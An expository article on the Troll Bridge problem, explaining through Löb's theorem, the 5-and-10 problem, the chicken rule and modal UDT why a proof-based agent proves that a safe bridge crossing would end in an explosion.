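# Troll Bridge: why an agent that acts on proofs refuses a safe crossing

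## The bridge, the troll and the logic the puzzle needs

Troll Bridge is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options given its beliefs and preferences. The agent here is a computer program that reasons by formal logic and must decide whether to cross a bridge. A troll underneath will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. The agent's logic is sound, so the bridge would hold. But the agent proves that crossing would end in an explosion, so it takes a worse route.

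Abram Demski, a researcher in decision theory, gave the problem its standard exposition in a 2019 forum post called *Troll Bridge*. Demski does not claim that situations like this are common. The problem is a counterexample to several theories of rational choice, which lead to a strange conclusion in a case simple enough for a reader to check every step of the reasoning. Those theories concern how to work out the consequences of an action that one may never take, a question any planner faces.

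### The story and the payoffs

The agent's goal is to reach the far side. Its payoff is +10 for crossing the bridge safely, 0 for taking a worse path through the stream, and −10 if the troll blows up the bridge with the agent on it. Only the order of these numbers matters for the basic puzzle, and other versions use different ones. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) assigns +1 to a safe crossing and allows any negative number for the explosion.

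In Demski's words, the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". To make this exact enough for a proof, the basic version counts the reason as dumb if the agent's logic is inconsistent, meaning that its axioms imply a contradiction. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a program with inconsistent axioms can prove that crossing yields +10 and also that it yields a million. If the program acts on whatever it can prove and crosses because of either proof, it has no good reason for crossing.

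| What the agent does | Its logic | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses the bridge | Consistent | +10 |
| Crosses the bridge | Inconsistent | −10 |
| Takes the stream | Either | 0 |

As a formula, the troll's rule is:

the bridge explodes ⟺ (the agent crosses) ∧ □⊥

The sign ⟺ means "if and only if", ∧ means "and", and □⊥ is the statement that the agent's logic proves a contradiction. A troll who enforced this rule would need unusual knowledge, since no finite search through a logical system's proofs can rule out a contradiction. *Achilles Heels* makes the troll omniscient. How the troll finds out doesn't matter, because the puzzle only needs each combination of action and logical fact to have a definite payoff.

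Demski credits the results, and most of the informal interpretation, to Sam Eisenstat. Demski thinks the troll probably came from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Eisenstat had already published the essential example, without a bridge, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. In it, a program picks one of two actions. Action 1 yields 10 if the logic is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 always yields 5. Eisenstat meant the example as a counterexample to Scott Garrabrant's conjecture about what it means to suppose something false in mathematics. Demski thought the bare mathematics made the problem hard to understand and hard to find with a search engine.

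### Peano arithmetic and its statements about proof

The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, which cover addition, multiplication and proof by induction. One can translate any computer program into a formula of arithmetic, so the agent can use PA to prove theorems about its own code and the rule that determines its payoff.

PA can also express facts about its own proofs. Following Kurt Gödel's 1931 work, logicians assign a code number to every formula and every proof. The claim "p codes a correct proof of the formula with number x" is then a claim about two numbers, which the language of PA can express. For a statement φ, □φ abbreviates "some number codes a PA proof of φ". ⊥ stands for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. So □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and its negation ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent.

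Everything that PA proves is true of the natural numbers, but some truths have no PA proof. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem gives an example, a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to ¬□G. This means G is true exactly when PA does not prove it. PA does not prove G, so by reasoning from outside PA we can see that G is true.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that PA, if consistent, does not prove ¬□⊥. Mathematicians have no serious doubt that PA is consistent, and they can prove it from the stronger axioms of set theory. The bridge is safe because PA is consistent, but an agent confined to PA cannot prove that consistency.

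PA leaves this open because its axioms are true of more than the ordinary natural numbers. They also hold in larger structures that contain the ordinary numbers and, beyond all of them, extra "nonstandard" ones. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* explains that a nonstandard number can satisfy the arithmetical definition of "codes a proof of 0 = 1", although the proof it codes would have infinitely many steps. In a structure with such a number, □⊥ holds and 0 = 1 is still false. PA cannot rule these structures out, so it cannot prove ¬□⊥.

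### Löb's theorem

Since PA proves only truths, it is tempting to suppose that PA could at least prove, for any given statement, "if this is provable, then it is true". In symbols that is □φ → φ. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that it almost never can:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

So PA can prove "if φ is provable in PA, then φ" only when it can prove φ itself. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed how strange this is using the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem at the time. It seemed harmless to claim that if the hypothesis was provable, then it was true. Yet if PA could prove that claim, it could prove the hypothesis itself. The same holds for any conjecture, including false ones.

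Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had asked in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence B equivalent to its own provability is provable, where PA proves B ↔ □B. Rineke Verbrugge notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* that half of this equivalence is □B → B, so PA proves B by Löb's theorem.

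The derivation needs three properties of □.

- **Necessitation.** If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. Given an actual proof, PA can check it.
- **Distribution.** PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Proofs of "if φ then ψ" and of φ combine into a proof of ψ.
- **Internal necessitation.** PA proves □φ → □□φ. This is the first property again, now as a theorem inside PA.

Löb's proof also needs a sentence that refers to its own provability. Gödel's diagonal lemma guarantees that for any statement φ there is a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then φ". Arbital illustrates this with "I am Santa Claus" as φ. Suppose that S is provable. Then a proof of S, combined with the fact that S is provable, gives a proof of "I am Santa Claus". If whatever is provable is true, then I am Santa Claus. This shows that if S is provable, then I am Santa Claus, which is equivalent to S. So S is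 now proved, and by the same argument I am Santa Claus. The faulty step is the assumption that "I am Santa Claus" is true if it is provable, which PA cannot prove. Löb's proof applies the same argument to statements for which PA can prove that implication.

Suppose, then, that PA proves □φ → φ. PA also proves each of the following lines.

1. S ↔ (□S → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □S → □(□S → φ), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
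3. □S → (□□S → □φ), from line 2 by distribution.
4. □S → □□S, by internal necessitation.
5. □S → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □S → φ, from line 5 and the supposition that PA proves □φ → φ.
7. S, because line 6 is the right-hand side of line 1.
8. □S, from line 7 by necessitation.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

The proof uses the supposition only at line 6. Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would prove ⊥ and be inconsistent.

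Necessitation applies only to statements that PA proves outright, as the exposition *Löb's Lemma* explains. If φ follows from PA only with an extra assumption X, one cannot conclude □φ under that assumption, because □ means "PA proves", not "PA together with X proves". The proof about the bridge begins by supposing that the agent crosses, so the reader has to keep track of which statements PA proves outright and which depend on that supposition.

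Löb's theorem can be applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, makes the players programs that can read each other's code. One of these programs, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Löb's theorem implies that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. Many people might expect both copies to defect, because each seems to be waiting for the other and so both proof searches should fail. When Critch posed a version with a limit on proof length to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of them got it wrong at first.

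In fact both copies cooperate. Let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code makes it cooperate if PA proves φ, and PA can verify this, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, and both programs find the proof and cooperate. The argument uses nothing about the game except that a proof of cooperation would make the programs cooperate. The result also holds when the programs can check only proofs up to some length, provided the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) derives this version for a similar program.

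This mechanism benefits FairBot, but it harms the agent in Troll Bridge, where the self-fulfilling statement is "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

### Conditional expectations and counterfactuals

To compare actions, an agent must estimate what each would lead to. A *conditional expectation* is the payoff the agent expects after updating its beliefs as if it had observed itself taking the action. A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would happen if the agent took the action, whether or not it does. The two can differ because an action may be evidence of something it does not cause. In a standard example, Smoking Lesion, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Smoking is therefore evidence that a person will get cancer, although quitting would not lower the risk.

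*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) ranks actions by their conditional expectations, and on the usual reading it recommends against smoking in that example. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) ranks them by counterfactuals and gives no reason to abstain. Philosophers normally tie CDT to cause and effect. Demski uses the label more broadly, for any theory that ranks actions by a notion of counterfactual separate from the conditional expectation, and the rest of this discussion does the same.

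The agent at the bridge looks for proofs of statements such as "if I cross, the payoff is +10" and picks the action with the best payoff it can prove. Demski classes this as a form of evidential decision theory (EDT), because the agent adds the action to its axioms and sees what follows, as it would with an observation. In a later post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that EDT gives the right counterfactuals after all, because a clever bookmaker could exploit any agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski still calls Troll Bridge a real and concerning problem for EDT in the same post.

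Switching to counterfactuals is difficult because the agent is a fixed program, so whether it crosses is a mathematical fact. If it does not cross, then "the agent crosses" is false in the same way that 0 = 1 is false, and asking what would have happened if it had crossed means supposing something logically impossible. Demski and Garrabrant call such suppositions counterlogicals in *Embedded Agency* (2019). The established technique for ordinary causes is to draw a diagram of what causes what, cut the links that lead into the action, and let the change spread only to the action's effects. Eisenstat points out that logic has no good analogue of this yet. In PA, valid inferences can run from an action back to the proof that produced it as easily as from the proof to the action.

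The troll destroys the bridge only if PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, and crossing cannot change that, so the agent could cross safely. Demski grants that it would be no surprise if an agent that acts only on proofs refused anyway, since it cannot prove that PA is consistent and so has no guarantee of safety. But the lack of a guarantee should only leave the agent unsure about the bridge. The puzzle is why the agent instead has a valid proof that crossing yields −10, and so expects an explosion that would not happen.

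## How the agent chooses by proof, and why it needs the chicken rule

In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. This causes trouble for a program that reasons about its own options. Suppose a program will return action 1. Then "if the program returns action 2, the payoff is 100" and "if the program returns action 2, the payoff is 0" are both true. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Vladimir Slepnev, 2011) gives the example that a different choice would have made Santa appear, which is true in the same sense. If the program and its surroundings are computable, PA can prove such statements, because a proof can trace the code and establish what the program returns.

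An agent that chooses by proof relies on statements of this form. A proof about the action it takes gives the real payoff, since PA proves only truths, but a valid proof about any other action may be useless for judging that action.

Using probabilities does not remove the difficulty. An agent that is certain it will take action 1 gives action 2 a probability of zero, so calculating a conditional expectation for action 2 requires dividing by zero. A little uncertainty makes the division possible, but the answer may still be useless. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Given that it takes the best action, the agent should conclude that it is damaged and pay a large sum for a reset. The best action therefore looks expensive, even though it does not cause the expense.

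### The 5-and-10 problem

In the standard example, an agent that cares only about money faces an easy choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. A is the bill it takes, and U is the amount it gets. The environment's code sets U to 5 if A = 5, and to 10 if A = 10.

*Embedded Agency* gives the agent the following program:

- Search for a PA proof of a statement "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x is greater than y.
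- If there is one, take the $5. Otherwise, take the $10.

This seems safe, because the true values, x = 5 and y = 10, do not meet the condition. To set aside how long the search takes, suppose the agent has a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program eventually stops. A program that searches all PA proofs for a certain theorem stops only if the theorem has a proof, so the agent can use the oracle to find out whether PA proves any given statement. A long enough ordinary search leads to the same result.

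Let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". PA proves each of these lines:

1. □P → A = 5. This follows from the agent's code: P has x = 5 and y = 0, so a proof of P makes the agent take the $5.
2. A = 5 → U = 5, from the environment's code.
3. A = 5 → ¬(A = 10), because the agent takes only one bill.
4. ¬(A = 10) → (A = 10 → U = 0), because a false antecedent implies everything.
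5. A = 5 → P. Line 2 gives the first half of P, and lines 3 and 4 give the second.
6. □P → P, from lines 1 and 5.
7. P, from line 6 by Löb's theorem.

The agent learns that PA proves P, and it takes the $5. P is then true, since the agent gets $5 for the $5 bill and never takes the $10. The agent turned down the $10 because of a proof that taking it would yield nothing, and the proof's conclusion is true only because the agent turned it down. *Embedded Agency* calls such a proof spurious.

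More thought would not help the agent, because the proof contains no mistake. Experience would not help either, as long as the agent never takes the $10 and sees what happens. People do not seem to get stuck like this. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone who knows they will take the $10 and, when asked about the $5, can only think that they would have to be blind to take it. This odd prediction makes the $5 look worse, so the person still chooses well, whereas the formal agent's odd prediction makes the $10 look worse.

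*Embedded Agency* concedes that the program is rigged, since it takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 when it does not. The paper then considers a fairer agent, which looks for any proof about both payoffs, shortest proofs first, and takes the bill with the higher payoff according to that proof. This agent takes the $10, because the honest proof is very short. But if someone replaces the environment with a more complicated program that provably does the same thing, the shortest proof is spurious, because an honest proof has to work through the complications and a spurious one can bypass them.

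Uncertainty about the situation doesn't prevent this either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still reason the same way about that case.

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) derives the failure for an agent that evaluates each bill separately. For each bill, the agent tests possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one that PA proves it would get if it took that bill. It then takes the bill with the higher stored payoff. Suppose it tests 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill. It always stores 5 for the $5 bill, because PA proves that taking that bill yields 5. If PA also proves A = 5, then PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, and hence that taking the $10 yields 0. The agent then stores 0 for the $10 bill and takes the $5. So PA proves □(A = 5) → A = 5, and by Löb's theorem it proves A = 5.

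This derivation depends on the agent knowing its search order. Without that knowledge, PA could not infer from the existence of a proof that the agent acts on it. Benson-Tilsen notes that if PA could always make this inference, it could prove in the same way that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a 2012 post, credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs threaten agents of this kind. The post demonstrates the problem with a program for an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks that it is valid and acts on it. A malicious supplier can make this agent choose badly using only valid proofs.

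### The explicit chicken rule

In each of these failures, the agent discards an action because of a statement that holds only since the agent does not take that action. Vladimir Nesov's remedy was to make sure that PA can never prove which actions the agent avoids. Slepnev's 2011 post builds it into an agent with a halting oracle:

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once.
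2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff u such that PA proves "if the agent takes this action, the payoff is u".
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

Step 1 is the chicken rule. Nesov's original wording, from April 2011, was "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The name comes from the game in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses.

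If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, the chicken rule never applies. Suppose PA proved that the agent does not take action a. The agent would then take a, and PA would have proved something false. A sound PA therefore has no such proof for any action, and the agent always goes on to step 2. The rule would make an agent jump off a cliff if it could prove that it will not jump, but if PA is sound, no such proof exists.

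Although the rule never fires, it changes what PA can prove. In the 5-and-10 problem, PA proves from the environment's code that taking the $10 yields 10. If it also proved that taking the $10 yields 0, it could prove that the agent does not take the $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, so PA would have proved something false. Because PA is sound, the only payoff it can prove for the $10 is the true one. The same holds for the $5, so the agent takes the $10.

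In the first version of this argument, Slepnev concluded that the logic would be inconsistent if the rule fired, and a reader pointed out that the right word was "unsound". A theory can be unsound without being inconsistent. For example, PA with □⊥ added as an axiom is unsound because the axiom is false, but it is consistent by Gödel's second theorem.

The chicken rule prevents the agent from predicting its own action. A proof that it takes the $10 would also prove that it does not take the $5, and the rule excludes such a proof. Someone reasoning outside PA can assume that PA is sound and conclude that the agent takes the $10, but this argument cannot be carried out in PA, which cannot prove its own soundness. Benson-Tilsen calls the remedy "not wholly satisfactory" because the agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent able to rewrite its own code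 would keep the rule. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski treats random exploration as related to the chicken rule, since both keep an agent from being sure that it will avoid an action.

Benson-Tilsen also proves that agents that store one payoff per action need something like the chicken rule. Such an agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the payoff it tests first for each action. The only search order that guarantees the best action, whatever the true payoffs are, tests the highest possible payoff first for every action.

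### Searching from the highest payoff down

Modal UDT uses that order. "Modal" refers to the logic of the symbol □, and UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent works out what would follow if its algorithm gave a certain output everywhere the algorithm runs. Demski now prefers the name "proof-based decision theory" because the design has little to do with the updateless part.

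Fallenstein's *Third-person counterfactuals* states the algorithm for a finite list of actions and a finite list of payoffs:

- Start with the highest payoff and work down to the lowest.
- At each payoff u, go through the actions in a fixed order. If PA proves "if the agent takes this action, the payoff is u", take the action and stop.
- If the whole search finds nothing, take a default action.

The algorithm has no separate chicken rule. Slepnev gave a similar design under a forum name, as cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, and Demski commented that it contains a sort of chicken rule implicitly. If PA proves that the agent avoids an action, PA can also prove that the action has a wonderful result, and this makes the agent want to take it. In more detail:

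1. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take action a.
2. Then PA also proves "if the agent takes a, the payoff is the highest possible", because the antecedent is false.
3. The agent checks the highest payoff first, so its search ends at a or earlier. It takes either a or some action b that comes before a in the list and for which PA also proves the highest payoff.
4. If it took a, PA would have proved something false. Since PA is sound, the agent takes b, and b really does give the highest payoff.

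A spurious proof that an action is *bad* does not affect the agent's choice, because the agent looks for proofs of high payoffs before low ones, and any action that PA has ruled out also has a proof of the highest payoff.

The exact result, given in Fallenstein's comment on Slepnev's post, is that either the agent finds no spurious proofs or it gets the highest payoff anyway. Step 3 shows why the shorter statement "if PA proves that the agent will not do something, the agent does it" is slightly too strong.

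Both cases occur in the 5-and-10 problem. Suppose the agent checks the $10 bill before the $5 bill. Its first check succeeds, since PA proves that taking the $10 yields 10. PA can verify this, so it proves that the agent takes the $10 and not the $5. PA therefore also proves, spuriously, that taking the $5 yields 10. This does no harm, because the agent has already stopped searching and gets the best payoff.

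Now suppose the agent checks the $5 bill first. If PA proved that taking the $5 yields 10, the agent would take the $5 and get 5, which would make the statement false. So PA has no such proof. The agent goes on to the $10 bill and takes it.

### What the design was meant to achieve

No one can build a halting oracle, so none of these agents was a plan for working software. Soares and Fallenstein, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted an exact definition of the best available action that practical methods could try to approximate. They argued that the usual definitions fail when the agent is a fixed program inside the world it reasons about. Conditional expectations are undefined for actions with probability zero, and counterfactuals based on cause and effect leave out logical connections, such as the fact that two copies of one program must act alike.

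Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, illustrate the proof-based approach with a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A proof-based agent first looks for a proof that one of its actions yields 3. It finds none, because its copy will match whatever it does. It then looks for a proof that an action yields 2, finds one for cooperation, and cooperates.

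No one has to tell the agent where in the environment its copy is. A proof about the whole environment automatically accounts for the copy, even if the copy's code looks different, as long as PA can prove the two programs equivalent. Proponents of the approach saw this as a main attraction. It is also why the agent has to reason about its own source code.

The idea developed over several forum posts. Slepnev's earlier *What a reduction of "could" could look like* explained what an agent could mean by its own alternatives, but not by those of other agents. Another early version searched for proofs up to a fixed length. Slepnev disliked that limit because nothing in the decision problem determined it. But without a limit, the agent might find a silly proof first and stop. The halting oracle and the chicken rule solved both problems and gave Slepnev a usable notion of optimality, in which the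 agent takes an action if PA proves that it is optimal.

*Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (Nisan, 2012) defines the agent as a formula of arithmetic instead of a program. The formula's value is either "cooperate" or "defect". If PA proves that the formula has one of these values, it has the other. If PA proves neither, the formula cooperates if PA proves that cooperating gives higher utility, and otherwise it defects. Nisan proved that two instances of the formula cooperate in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, assuming that PA remains consistent when one adds the axiom that PA is consistent. The original proof used Löb's theorem. Slepnev suspected that this was unnecessary, and Nisan later posted a proof without it.

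Later work proved an optimality theorem for modal UDT. According to a comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein checked that the theorem should hold both for agents with an explicit chicken rule and for agents that search from the highest payoff down.

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that the approach has limits. It can identify the best action only if PA can prove what that action leads to, which may be impossible when chance plays a part or when other agents are searching for proofs about this one. It can also misjudge other agents. For example, the algorithm might be asked what a program that always chooses Low should have done when High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1. PA proves that the program does not choose Med, so it also proves that if the program chooses Med, it gets 3. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it names Med as the best action.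 An agent can respond to a proof that it avoids an action by taking that action, but it cannot make another program do the same.

### When the agent takes an unwise action

An action is unwise if PA proves that it yields less utility than some other action. A modal UDT agent takes an unwise action only if the agent's logic is defective, and the kind of defect matters for Troll Bridge.

Suppose PA proves that action a yields u and that action b yields a higher payoff v. Suppose that the agent nevertheless takes a, and that a comes first in its list of actions. Then:

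1. The proof about b would have ended the search at v at the latest. Since the agent took a, it must have found a proof that a yields v or more.
2. PA also proves that a yields u, which is less than v. The two results are incompatible, so PA proves that the agent does not take a.
3. It follows that PA proves "if the agent takes a, the payoff is the highest possible". This is the first statement that the agent checks.
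4. PA can verify that this check succeeds and that the agent then takes a. So PA proves that the agent takes a.
5. Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, so PA is inconsistent.

If another action came first in the list, line 4 would fail, because PA could not rule out that the search had stopped at that earlier action. We could then conclude only that PA is unsound, since it proves that the agent does not take a when in fact the agent does. An explicit chicken rule leads to the same results, because the proof in line 2 triggers the rule.

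PA is consistent, so the agent never takes an unwise action. PA can carry out the five steps using the agent's code and the basic properties of □, which proves that if the agent takes an unwise action, then □⊥. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot conclude from this that the agent never takes such an action.

As Demski explains in *Troll Bridge*, the chicken rule ensures that for every action, some structure satisfies the agent's axioms and has the agent taking that action. When an unwise action comes first in the list, the five steps hold in every such structure for that action. The agent's reasoning about the action therefore describes only nonstandard structures in which □⊥ is true, which is the condition under which the troll blows up the bridge.

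## The proof that crossing ends in an explosion

The troll punishes the very defect that PA finds behind an unwise crossing. Turning this into a proof requires the agent's exact program. Let "cross" stand for the statement that the agent crosses, and let U be its payoff: −10 if it crosses and □⊥ is true, 10 if it crosses otherwise, and 0 if it takes the stream. The agent in *Troll Bridge* runs through a list of checks and acts on the first one that succeeds:

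1. If PA proves "cross → U = 10", cross.
2. If PA proves "¬cross → U = 10", stay off the bridge.
3. If PA proves "cross → U = 0", cross.
4. If PA proves "¬cross → U = 0", stay off the bridge.
5. If every check fails, stay off the bridge.

This is modal UDT for two actions, with crossing first in the list. A simpler agent shows the same behavior. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat points out that the payoff of the safe action is obvious, so an agent that cannot prove the higher payoff for the risky action has no reason to search further. For the bridge, this leaves a single rule:

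cross ↔ □(cross → U = 10)

The agent crosses if PA proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise it takes the stream. It searches proofs of any length. "Cross" appears on both sides because the program looks for proofs about itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the logic of □ to build similar players. They can cooperate with programs that have different code, but never with an opponent that defects.

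One reader of Demski's post asked how anyone can draw conclusions from an agent's source code, given the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. This rules out a method that works for all programs, but one can still analyze a particular program. The proof about the bridge needs very little analysis. It uses the fact that if the agent crossed, the condition for crossing must have been met.

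### The proof, step by step

Let E be the statement "cross → U = −10". The following argument takes place inside PA and concerns the simple agent.

1. Suppose □E: PA proves that crossing yields −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. □(cross → U = 10), from line 2, because the agent crosses only if PA proves this.
4. □¬cross, from lines 1 and 3, because U cannot be both −10 and 10.
5. □□(cross → U = 10), from line 3 by internal necessitation.
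6. □cross, from line 5, because PA can prove from the agent's code that a proof of "cross → U = 10" makes the agent cross.
7. □⊥, from lines 4 and 6.
8. U = −10, from lines 2 and 7, by the troll's rule.
9. E, which follows from line 1 alone, since lines 2 to 8 show that if the agent crosses, then U = −10.
10. □E → E, which no longer depends on any supposition.
11. E, from line 10 by Löb's theorem.

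PA therefore proves that crossing ends in an explosion. It also proves that the stream yields 0. If PA proved that crossing yields 10, the agent would cross, and lines 3 to 7 would then produce a contradiction in PA. Since PA is consistent, it has no such proof, so the agent takes the stream.

Demski's shorter version of the proof goes directly from the conflicting results in lines 1 and 3 to the conclusion that PA is inconsistent, on the grounds that −10 would equal 10. A commenter noticed that the two results conflict only if the agent crosses, so together they prove that it does not cross, which is not a contradiction. The commenter then completed the contradiction with a proof that the agent *does* cross. Lines 5 and 6 give that proof for the simple agent.

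The commenter's repair applies to the agent with five checks, which might cross because of check 1 or check 3. Either check conflicts with line 1, so □¬cross follows in both cases. The rest repeats the earlier argument about an unwise action that comes first in the list. PA also proves "cross → U = 10", so check 1 succeeds, which gives □cross and then □⊥.

Another commenter filled the gap with a proof by contradiction. If PA is consistent, an agent of this kind cannot have a proof that it will stay off the bridge. But according to line 4 it has one, so PA is inconsistent.

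### Where to apply Löb's theorem

The order of the last few lines matters. Demski's version applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in a comment discussion with Demski that this is not valid in general. An assumption A can imply □B → B without implying B.

To see why, let A be the statement □B → B, so that A trivially implies □B → B. If we could apply Löb's theorem while assuming A, PA would prove (□B → B) → B for every B. When B is ⊥, this formula is equivalent to □⊥, so PA would prove its own inconsistency. The step would be valid if □ referred to PA with A added as an axiom.

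The proof about the bridge avoids the problem because E already begins with "if the agent crosses". Line 9 discharges that supposition and line 10 discharges the other one. The proof then applies Löb's theorem to a statement that PA proves outright.

In *All of Archimedes's Comments + Replies*, the forum commenter Archimedes objected instead to the suppositions themselves, arguing that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove U = −10 under the assumption that the agent has already crossed, so Löb's theorem does not apply. Demski replied that a proof may suppose anything. Supposing □E only means asking what would follow from it, and the steps up to line 10 are valid whether or not PA proves E.

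Archimedes also offered a parody that replaces "U = −10" with "1 = 2", so that the same reasoning seems to show that crossing implies 1 = 2. The parody fails at line 8. Its suppositions lead to □(1 = 2), the statement that PA *proves* 1 = 2, but Löb's theorem would require 1 = 2 itself, and PA cannot get from the first to the second. In the original proof, PA can go from "PA is inconsistent" (□⊥) to "U = −10" because the troll's rule makes the payoff depend on □⊥.

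### The second route, through Gödel's theorem

Eisenstat's original proof relies on Gödel's second theorem, which also holds for theories that add an axiom to PA. Translated to the bridge, it starts by adding an axiom to PA: "the agent crosses, and the bridge does not explode". Call the resulting theory T. Then T proves the following:

1. PA is consistent, since otherwise the bridge would have exploded.
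2. PA proves that crossing yields 10, since the agent crossed.
3. PA proves that the agent crosses, since it can verify what such a proof makes the agent do.
4. PA therefore proves that the agent crosses and gets 10. So PA already proves the axiom that distinguishes T from PA.
5. T is consistent, because adding an axiom that a consistent theory already proves cannot create a contradiction.

So T proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T is inconsistent, which means PA refutes the added axiom. In other words, PA proves that if the agent crosses, the bridge explodes.

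PA can also carry out the argument of Gödel's theorem about itself, so it proves □¬□⊥ → □⊥: if PA proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. This leads to an exact description of when the simple agent crosses:

cross ↔ □⊥

From right to left, suppose □⊥. An inconsistent PA proves everything, including "cross → U = 10", so the agent crosses. From left to right, suppose the agent crosses. As before, PA proves both "cross → U = 10" and "cross", so it proves U = 10. The agent gets 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency, ¬□⊥, and □⊥ follows by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

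Logicians call □⊥ the *fixed point* of the agent's rule. It is equivalent to crossing but does not mention the agent, even though the rule defined crossing in terms of proofs about crossing. The agent therefore crosses exactly when the troll blows up the bridge.

### Checking the result on a chain of worlds

A reader who distrusts these derivations can check the result without using Löb's theorem explicitly. The check uses an endless chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Connectives such as "and" and "if" work as usual within each world, and ⊥ is false in all of them. □φ holds at a world exactly when φ holds at every lower-numbered world.

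World 0 has no lower worlds, so □φ holds there for every φ, including ⊥. □⊥ is false at every other world, because ⊥ is false at world 0. World 0 therefore represents the nonstandard structures in which □⊥ is true.

Two standard results apply to any statement built from ⊥, □ and the ordinary connectives. PA proves the statement exactly when it holds at every world in the chain. The statement is true of the natural numbers exactly when it holds at some world and every world above it.

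The agent's choice at each world depends only on the worlds below it, so we can work out its behavior by starting at the bottom of the chain.

| World | □⊥ | □(cross → U = 10) | What the agent does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | True | True | Crosses | −10 |
| 1 | False | False | Takes the stream | 0 |
| 2 | False | False | Takes the stream | 0 |
| Every higher world | False | False | Takes the stream | 0 |

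At world 0, every statement that begins with □ holds, so the agent crosses. One of those statements is □⊥, so the bridge explodes. At world 1, the agent checks whether "cross → U = 10" holds at world 0. It does not, so the agent takes the stream. The check also fails at every higher world, because world 0 is below them all.

The statement "cross → U = −10" holds at world 0 because of the explosion, and at every other world because the agent does not cross. Since it holds at every world, PA proves it. The statement "cross → U = 10" fails at world 0 and holds everywhere else, so it is true of the natural numbers, but PA does not prove it. The agent stays off the bridge at every other world because of what happens at world 0, where its logic is inconsistent.

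### Three claims about the refusal

The argument establishes three things, which are easy to run together:

- The agent does not cross.
- PA does not prove that crossing is safe.
- PA proves that crossing would end in an explosion.

The first two are no surprise, since the agent acts only on proofs and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

The third claim is much stronger, as Eisenstat points out for the version without a bridge. Someone might reasonably be unsure what would happen if the agent took the risky action, but it is surprising that a theory of counterfactuals would imply the less intuitive answer with *certainty*.

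A program that crosses without searching for any proof faces the same troll and bridge, but PA does not prove that its crossing ends in an explosion. PA proves that the program crosses and that the payoff is 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it is not, but it does not prove which payoff the program gets. PA does prove that crossing ends in an explosion for the agent that needs a proof before it will cross, because that agent's crossing would imply that PA had proved something it can prove only if it is inconsistent.

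Line 3 introduces this inference, from the agent's crossing back to the proof that must have caused it. Eisenstat calls the step causally backwards.

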